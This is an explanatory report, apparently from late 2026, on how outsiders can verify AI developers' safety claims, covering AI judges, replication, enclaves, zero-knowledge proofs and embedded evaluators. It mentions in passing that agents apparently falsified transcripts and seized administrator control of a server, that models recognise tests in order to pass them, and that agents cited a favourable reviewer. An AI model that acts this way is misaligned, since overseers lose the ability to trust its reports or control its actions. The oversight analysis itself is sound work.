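Anthropic announced that Claude closed 85% of the deception gap and the humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several long searches, and the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed around two thirds of the gap.

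The humans could not test or revise their ideas, so the paper does not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores. On a single benchmark of 200 questions, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would score about nine points too high by chance, though averaging several benchmarks reduces this error. The paper acknowledges the bias and interprets the result as evidence for having agents search widely and people refine what they find. It also acknowledges that researchers at leading developers might have done better, and that the results may not extend to research that no benchmark can measure.

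### Two papers rejected by people who knew the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus GPU time.

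The agents did all the engineering, apart from a few interventions by the organisers, such as a bug fix and a deadline extension. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals, found that they failed, and argued that no such detector could exist. The project's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

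That error matters for safety research, where a null result is often reassuring. Suppose an agent runs a few weak tests for hidden goals and reports that it found none. The report would look like good news, but it would be about as weak as evidence as an unanswered negative confirmation request. Nguyen could recognise the error because he had spent months on the same problem.

The original authors are the closest these studies come to an independent source, such as a bank that confirms a balance from its own records. They had answered the question before the agent did, and the agent could not look up their answer. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The two reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and another of the original authors was on its core team. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for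 doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They released the expert reviews so that others can judge, and they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had mostly the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers judged whether the work deserved publication, which is a stricter test than whether its numbers were right. The contrast with Anthropic's study is still informative because the same model, Opus 4.8, did the work in both. It did well when it could use a score to check whether it was improving, and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

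The agents had also asked AI tools to review their drafts. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether this reviewer recognises poor work or rejects everything. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

### An index rated by the models it measures

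In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research Claude does. The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and Anthropic worked this out from internal records such as Slack messages.

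Anthropic's own models rated how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods. If the same model used the same instructions for both months, the rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss as a rating error. The 26% figure is less certain because it depends on where a rater draws the line between helping and leading. Asking the staff would not settle the figure either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Anthropic risk report, points to research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys.

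An outside team could test the index by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings. Anthropic would have to give the team access to the records and let it draw the sample. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index from their own data and have third parties validate it.

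Anthropic relies on models to review its agents' work because there is so much of it. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Mint reports that a monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 of their transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases a week reach a human.

### Why a second AI may not be a second source

A developer could address these problems by having another company's model check the work. This helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, but several studies suggest that models from different companies make many of the same ones.

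*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. If models chose at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would typically pick the most popular one. Some of these questions may have mistakes in the answer key, in which case the models were right and a researcher who relied on the key would be wrong.

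*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both erred. Models shared wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer, had the same basic design, or were individually more accurate. A developer looking for a competent second judge would therefore tend to choose one whose mistakes resemble those of the first.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance. They found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. They also trained strong models on a weaker model's labels and found that much of the benefit came from knowledge the weaker model had and the stronger one lacked. A second model is likewise useful because it knows things the first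 does not.

As in the earlier odds example, a second approval through the same channel adds little evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a result has a 20% chance of being unsound, and that an AI judge approves 90% of sound results and 20% of unsound ones. One approval lowers the chance that the result is unsound to about 5%. Approval from a second judge with the same accuracy and independent errors would lower it to about 1%. But if the second judge approves 60% of the unsound results that the first wrongly approved, its approval lowers the chance only to about 3.6%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at about 5%.

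Like AI judges, AI researchers can converge. When Anthropic's agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used one published technique. For work on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from. The agents' proposals varied at first, but in the second half of the run nearly all of them belonged to one family of methods. The agents had read the same literature and were following the same leaderboard. Agreement among several agents on one method is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one.

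### What a proof checker confirms

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by writing theorems and proofs in Lean, a computer language with a checker that tests every step against a small set of logical rules. The checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, and anyone can run the checker on their own computer, so readers don't need to trust the author, the author's employer or the model that found the proof.

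On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. To check one of those, a reader has to find a mathematician willing to work through the argument, and checking them all would take many mathematicians.

Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the theorem in the manuscript. For example, if somebody states a theorem about whole numbers that are both below 3 and above 5, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such numbers exist. Real mistakes are subtler and usually occur in a definition. A reader also has to check that the author has not added an extra assumption as an axiom. But the statement and its definitions are normally much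 shorter than the proof, so a person has far less to check.

Alignment research has no equivalent of a proof checker, because nobody has written a formal statement that a model is aligned. A program can confirm that a trained model scored 82% on a benchmark, and anybody with the model can run the benchmark again. But most of the work in alignment research is judging whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, such as deception. The corresponding step in mathematics is reading a formal statement to check that it says what was intended.

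### Replication by another team with another model

The practical substitute for a proof checker is replication, in which another team independently repeats the experiment to see whether the result holds. Replication provides stronger evidence than a review of the write-up because the second team produces its own records.

For a study like Anthropic's, the second team needs:

- the training code and data for each method, or the code that generates the data;
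- the exact versions of the small models;
- the benchmark questions and scoring programs;
- the list of every attempt, including the failures.

Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks. Their small models are openly available, and each method is a self-contained program, so outsiders already have much of what they need to check the results.

Rerunning the ten winning methods, training each three times for half an hour, would take 15 GPU-hours plus the time for testing. Repeating the whole search with another developer's model would cost more. At the paper's rate of $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for 48 hours costs $960 per fault, and they would also need up to 240 GPU-hours. The study's larger experiments, in which twelve agents with eight GPUs each worked for a week on one bigger model, used up to about 16,000 GPU-hours per model. An academic group could afford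 to rerun the winning methods or repeat the search, but probably not to repeat the larger experiments.

Outsiders could not repeat the experiment closest to real use at any budget, because they do not have the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it used. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training that version and closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. Anthropic could let a second team work on the early version inside the company, or hand over the audit transcripts so that people and another developer's model could regrade them. Regrading would test the judge but not the conversations, because the second team would still depend on the scenarios that the first auditor invented.

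Replication can also mislead when the second team reuses too much of the first team's work, such as its dataset. For power seeking and privacy violation, the unseen test came from the same benchmark as some of the tests the agents were optimising. If that benchmark has a flaw, like wrong labels, a second team that downloads it will reproduce the flaw and report agreement.

The choice of target model can mislead too. For each fault, Chen and colleagues picked the small model with the most room to improve. This is a sensible way to find out whether a fix works, but some models score badly on a benchmark partly by chance, and their scores will tend to rise on a new test even without a fix. The choice also leaves open how well the methods would work on a model that already behaves fairly well. A second team should draw its target models at random from a list, or at least choose them before it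 sees any results.

Errors in the metric are the hardest to find. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks not used in the optimisation, it closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. A second team using only the first benchmark would have confirmed the 70.9% exactly. Similarly, a team that adopted the main study's rule for general ability would again find that all ten winning methods passed, and might not notice the falls in instruction-following.

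A second team should write some tests of its own and run them without knowing the original scores. If it knows that the first team got 82%, it will look harder for mistakes when it gets 50% than when it gets 80%. Giving the team the trained model and the claim to be tested, but no figures, is like sending a blank confirmation request in an audit.

Teams that write their own tests will disagree more often, and it will not always be clear why. If one team finds that a method stops a model from deceiving and a second finds that it does not, the method may have failed, or the teams may have tested different things under the same name. An auditor whose figure differs from the bank's can compare the two ledgers line by line to find the difference. The research teams would have to run each other's trained models and tests, and might then find that they had defined deception differently.

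## Cryptographic and hardware proof of what was tested

Another research team can rerun Chen and colleagues' winning methods on the same models because it can download them. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6 Astra, so readers have only OpenAI's word that the near-final version Apollo Research tested matches the released one. If it doesn't, Apollo's results accurately describe a different model from the one released.

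### Guessing from the replies

An outsider who suspects a swap can send prompts to the service and study the responses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as a consumer problem called model substitution, in which a company secretly answers with a different model from the one it advertises and charges for. The substitute is typically cheaper to run, such as a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) less precisely. The company can also mix answers from the two models, or use the real one only for questions it recognises as coming from a benchmark.

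Statistical checks catch some of this. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a different base model 78% of the time. It flagged a slight change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are, only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the only change was how much reasoning it did. (Its estimate of how much had been swapped was much lower in that case, 0.14 compared with 0.53, so a careful auditor would not treat the two alike.)

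*API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest companies choose their own temperature, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. Its method allows for this by comparing the service's replies with those of a copy of the advertised model that the auditor runs locally. Auditors don't have such a copy of a closed model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reports that audits that look only at output or style often perform poorly against realistic substitution. A model that got one more round of training after the outside test would probably be even harder to detect, because it would closely resemble the tested version.

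### Hashes and signed logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one weight in a model's file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of a model's weights before a test commits itself to that exact file without revealing it.

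The tester then hashes the file on the test machine, and after release somebody hashes it on the machines that serve customers. If all three hashes match, the weights are the same. With a closed model, though, the developer's own staff would normally compute the second and third hashes, so those hashes are still the company's own records.

The EU's code of practice for AI providers, whose transparency chapter dates from July 2025 (AGORA, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, 2025), has the same gap. It comes with a form that asks for evidence of a model's authenticity. A provider that distributes the model's files can give a secure hash, but one that runs the model as a service can give a web address, which is no evidence of which weights the service is running.

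A hash of the weights also leaves out the software and instructions used with them. RUSI (2026), a British security think tank, distinguishes the model, meaning the trained network, from the system created by building it into a product. Since GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, a useful commitment would also cover the harness, the standing instructions and the safety filters.

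A signed log uses hashes to protect records. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry n = HASH(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

If somebody later edits or removes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. The log's keeper signs the latest hash and sends it at short intervals to an outsider, who records the time and can then detect any rewriting of older entries. Large logs use a tree of hashes, called a Merkle tree, so that about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte, are enough to show that one entry belongs to a log of a billion.

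If an outsider had received a signed hash of the agents' message board every hour in July, Wijk and colleagues could have checked whether the agents had altered it. But hashes would not have exposed the 96 transcripts that agents appear to have falsified, because a hash can show that an entry hasn't changed but not that it was true when recorded, and it can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

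### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed part of a computer. A program inside it runs on encrypted memory, and the machine's operating system and administrators are not supposed to be able to read or change anything there. The chip also holds a secret key that should never leave it. On request, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement with three parts:

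- measurements, which are hashes of the software that the enclave loaded;
- any extra data the program adds, such as the hash of a model;
- a signature that anyone can check against the chip vendor's public key.

Anyone relying on an attestation needs to check its measurements as well as its signature, just as an auditor needs to check the figures in a bank's letter as well as the letterhead. Amazon's enclaves have a debug mode that removes their protection, and an enclave in that mode still issues signed attestations, with zeros in place of the main measurements, according to Prowler's *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who’s Checking the Enclave?*.

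Audits could use this technology, which developers already have other reasons to use. Anthropic describes servers that "can prove themselves trustworthy" as a way to protect its model weights from thieves and its users' data from exposure.

### Attestable Audits from start to finish

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built an audit that runs inside an enclave. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to see the test questions, which it could use to cheat. A regulator, the model's users and Amazon, which supplies the enclaves, are also involved. The procedure goes like this:

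1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image, creates a fresh pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that includes the public key.
3. The developer checks the attestation's signature and measurements, then sends the weights in a form that only this enclave can decrypt. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
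4. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the software.
5. The enclave publishes one overall score, with an attestation that ties it to the hashes of the model and the test, in a public log. Then it shuts down.
6. Later, a user connects to another enclave. It fetches the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and stops if the hash is wrong. The user sends an encrypted prompt and gets back the answer with a signed statement linking the model, its score, the prompt and the answer.

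The user ends up with evidence that this answer came from a model with a particular hash, and that the model got a particular score on a particular test. The weights, the questions and the user's prompt all stay secret. (As printed, the pseudocode for step 5 signs the two hashes but not the score, although the text says the attestation covers it. This is presumably a slip, but an engineer who copied it would leave the score open to alteration.)

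Because an enclave publishes an attestation when it starts, a log of these attestations would also show how many audits began. If a developer ran the test ten times and reported only the best run, anyone reading the log could see that there were nine others and ask about them.

Schnabl and colleagues tried the design on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks.

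| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip (GPU), no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's overhead figure of 21.7 times compares the ordinary processor, without the enclave, with the GPU. Generating 500 replies of 256 tokens would take about 19 hours in the enclave and 11 minutes on the GPU. Most of the gap comes from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times.

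I would worry more about the design than the cost. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the test ran on a copy quantized to 4 bits.

In the design, another enclave makes the small copy and signs a statement that it came from the full model, and the paper accepts an audit of the copy as a valid approximation of an audit of the full model. But the copy scored 51.4% on the knowledge test and the less compressed version on the GPU scored 58.9%, so a user of the full model could be relying on a noticeably different model's score.

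The other weakness is that only the score leaves the enclave, so an auditor can't look through the attempts for cheating the way METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. The auditor would learn only of the kinds of cheating that the test code already checks for.

Evaluators have begun to use enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, from the software non-profit OpenMined, describes a small pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic that used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later pilot in which the AI auditing institute AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. The American standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined, partly to inform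 voluntary standards.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for a trusted chip. The developer commits to the weights, runs the model on a prompt, then computes a proof that the answer came from those weights and that prompt. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the weights.

A short proof can cover trillions of calculations. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main technique, called sumcheck. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum of products. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. In each round the checker sends a random number and the developer must give an answer consistent with it. A developer who began with a false total will almost certainly fail. For operations that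 aren't sums, the proof shows that each input and its output appear together in a table of valid pairs.

The checker also has to compare the commitment with the one the developer announced for the model, which is an explicit step in *NanoZK* (2026). Without this comparison, the proof shows only that some model produced the answer.

Making the proof takes the most computation. The figures below, listed by Xia and colleagues, come from the systems' own developers. The hardware and settings differ too much to rank the systems.

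| System | Model size (parameters) | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | One pass over 2,048 tokens | About 13 minutes |
| DeepProve | 270 million | A whole generated answer | 86 tokens a minute |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One step of fine-tuning | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Attestable (a company) | 31 billion | Generated text | 53 tokens a second |

Measurements by others vary widely. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds (about 6.5 minutes) for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues timed one layer of a model that size and extrapolated to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers.

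A model normally makes one pass for every token it writes, so longer answers take more work to prove. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of 23 days of commitments and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. That now looks too pessimistic, because the weights don't change between tokens, so the developer can commit to them once, and newer systems prove a whole answer together.

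Attestable's claimed speed would be a huge improvement if it held up. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that, as of 12 August, nobody outside the company could rerun its benchmarks, and that the company had not declared which proof system it used, so nobody could review the system's soundness.

Even a valid proof can mislead. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model's weights to whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, so the proof may cover a slightly different model from the one customers use. Xia and colleagues also warn that a provider can choose weights that make a large network do only the work of a small one, and the proof will still pass. The reworked zkLLM code they tested did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so someone could alter the weights and the proof would still verify.

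Schemes that need less computation offer weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes one in which the provider commits to all the model's intermediate values and then reveals those along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12, but the scheme's security depends on an assumption about how models differ from one another, as well as on standard cryptography.

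### Proofs of training

Some claims about alignment are about how a model was trained. For example, METR gave OpenAI credit for not training GPT-5.6 Sol to hide its reasoning, but no outsider can confirm that by examining the finished model.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the first proof of this type, mainly to settle who owned a stolen model and to check work done by hired computers. The developer records the starting weights, the order in which it used the training data, and the weights at intervals during training. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training in each, and checks that it arrives at nearly the same weights, since hardware differences prevent an exact match. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take at least as much computing as real training.

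*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) later showed that these proofs could still be forged. Newer proposals replace or strengthen verification by repeated training. VeriLoRA generates a cryptographic proof of each fine-tuning step, which takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Xia and colleagues describe a system that commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later recomputes a random sample of them in trusted hardware. It slows training by 11% to 36%, and for a 14-billion-parameter model it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

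*zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only that the finished model reaches the claimed training objective on inputs the auditor picks. The proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, however long the training took, but it doesn't cover everything that went into the training.

Sampling works well for checking whether a developer did the work it claims, since it would quickly catch one that skipped half the training. It works less well for checking alignment. If a developer trained the model on the test questions in 10 of 100,000 training steps and misdescribed those steps, a verifier who repeated 300 random steps would have only about a 3% chance of including one of them.

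### The chip maker and the owner of the machine

An attestation is a reply from a third party, so an auditor has to ask who that party is and what it knows. It is primarily the chip maker, whose key the signature relies on. A great many audits would depend on a few firms, as with the intermediaries in bank confirmation.

The chip maker also decides which measurements count as valid. NVIDIA has warned that when a repair permanently switches off a faulty memory channel, older versions of its driver software reject the chip even though it is genuine. Outsiders have trouble checking such decisions because the company's protected-GPU system is proprietary and has few published specifications, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). Chip makers have no obvious reason to fake an attestation for one customer, but AI developers are among their largest customers. An auditor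 would want to know if the audited company were one of the largest customers of a supplier who confirmed its balance.

Who physically holds the machine matters just as much. According to SecurityWeek, researchers used physical access in 2025 to break Intel's and AMD's enclave protections, and said that this also broke Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD (2025) gave the same answer and said it planned no mitigations.

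Intel also advises people who rely on an attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected, and says that owners can show which machines they control. In an audit of an AI company, the owner is often the audited entity or its business partner, as in the Gemini pilot, which ran on Google's own cloud. It would be better to put the machine in a building that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to trust, but then a break in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the questions.

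Physical attacks matter less when the suspect is the AI system. Enclaves are built to keep out attackers much like the agents that took administrator control of an OpenAI server in July, and those agents had no way to open the server's case. Flaws in an enclave's software would still be a danger, as would an AI system that had written part of that software.

### A true score on the wrong test

If all of this works perfectly, an attestation establishes that model M scored S on test T and that nobody swapped the model, edited the log or invented the score. It does not establish whether T measures alignment.

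In Schnabl and colleagues' toxicity test, a small language model judged whether each reply was toxic, and it flagged 12 of the 500 replies from the enclave. If a model had lied politely to every user, none of its replies would have been flagged, and the enclave would still have signed the result. OpenAI could likewise have truthfully attested that Astra never attacked the forbidden target in the company's own test, but that would not have made AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks any less worrying.

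Attestation adds more when the test is better at catching misaligned models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, that an aligned model passes the test 95% of the time, and that a misaligned one passes 70% of the time because it usually recognises the test. Without attestation, suppose there is also a 10% chance that the developer would report a pass regardless of the result. An unattested pass then lowers the chance of misalignment from 20% to 16.0%, and an attested pass lowers it to 15.6%. If a misaligned model passes only 5% of the time, the figures are 3.7% without attestation and 1.3% with it.

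## Auditors and embedded evaluators at AI companies

An attestation can't establish whether a test would catch a misaligned model. Somebody has to judge that, and they need to know how the developer trained the model, what other tests it ran, and how the model behaved when the developer's staff used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

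Financial auditors routinely work in their clients' offices and read the books there. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators on somewhat similar terms. Embedded evaluators are assessors from another organisation who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems and staff.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit of an AI developer can give. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a true finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. For example, an audit might correctly find that a developer's main product is safe but miss a riskier model that only its staff use.

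| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Access | Rough cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Most of what the company states | Several versions of one system, through the developer's interface, and a few internal documents, for some weeks or months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews, for months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
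| AAL-3, high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine anything, for years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | All of this, plus inspections at short notice and tests of the hardware, continuously | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

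The costs and dates are loose estimates from January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of leading models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

The lower half of the scale is less demanding than a financial audit. American financial auditors must seek reasonable assurance that a company's accounts are free of material fraud as well as material error. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the developer's tests and can catch sloppy work or cherry-picked results, but is unlikely to catch deliberate deception like that of Satyam's managers.

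AAL-3 and AAL-4 would deal with deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider neither feasible yet. An AAL-3 auditor has to be able to detect a large training run that the developer has not disclosed. That requires tracking the developer's computing power closely enough to notice any unexplained use, which the paper describes as technically challenging, and cryptographic proofs of training, which are still slow or incomplete. An AAL-3 audit also needs several accredited firms on contracts lasting years, paid by somebody other than the developer, and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports. Some of these institutions do not exist yet.

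AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. It would use logs that reveal tampering, destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes, and give the same job to several audit teams that share no tools or sources. The separate teams would guard against an accomplice, which the American confirmation rule does not require. Even the dates in the table assume that heavy investment starts soon.

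The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. According to the paper, a listed author doesn't necessarily endorse all of it. OpenAI later chose all three organisations as assessors.

### Whom the developers let in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

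Both developers, worried about trade secrets, then sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

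METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

Other evaluators at Anthropic get less access than METR, which has the highest of three tiers the company is developing. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is also at an early stage.

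OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. The table applies an auditor's questions to the main arrangements at both companies.

| Evaluator | Who sets the subject | How the evidence reaches the evaluator | What the developer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, outside the three excluded areas | Through its own access to internal systems | Publication of some details, but not the findings |
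| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited to one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic supplies it | Publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed in advance, as four claims about whether models subvert oversight | OpenAI supplies selected models, data and records | Access to some information, and publication of some details |
| METR at OpenAI | METR, within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | Access that it has not agreed to |
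| Transluce at OpenAI | Agreed in advance, as a review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Access that it has not approved |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks during training and the developer rewards good results. METR's review of one such training run is valuable because it may find misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, on OpenAI's premises, of how well the company's tests capture behaviour such as deception. That review could answer the question attestation leaves open, although six weeks is short.

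The fourth assessor, Goodfire, studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its job is closer to consulting than auditing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an auditor would still have to disclose such talks.

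OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz and other critics took to mean employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, and that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Anthropic's terms with METR are better for an outside reader, mainly because METR can look for evidence itself.

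### Talking to the staff

OpenAI's tightest limits are on contact with its employees. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, reports that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If another employee approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations.

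Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because employees write those messages to get their work done, which makes them the closest thing inside a developer to a bank's ledger. A manager who knows that an assessor is coming can prepare for an interview, but would find it much harder to alter two years of old messages.

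Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a safety test had been skipped, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a second source to publish that.

OpenAI can reasonably defend this rule, since one employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, but the rule also gives the company some control over evidence against itself. As a safeguard, Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to make a statement and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. Auditors treat a client's refusal to let a bank answer them as a warning, and readers of Apollo's reports should treat OpenAI's refusals the same way.

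Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential. Apollo plans two reports from a four-month stay, so its full results are unlikely to appear before spring 2027.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had already completed one project inside Anthropic, though the company regards that project as separate from the embedded programme. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main measurement was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

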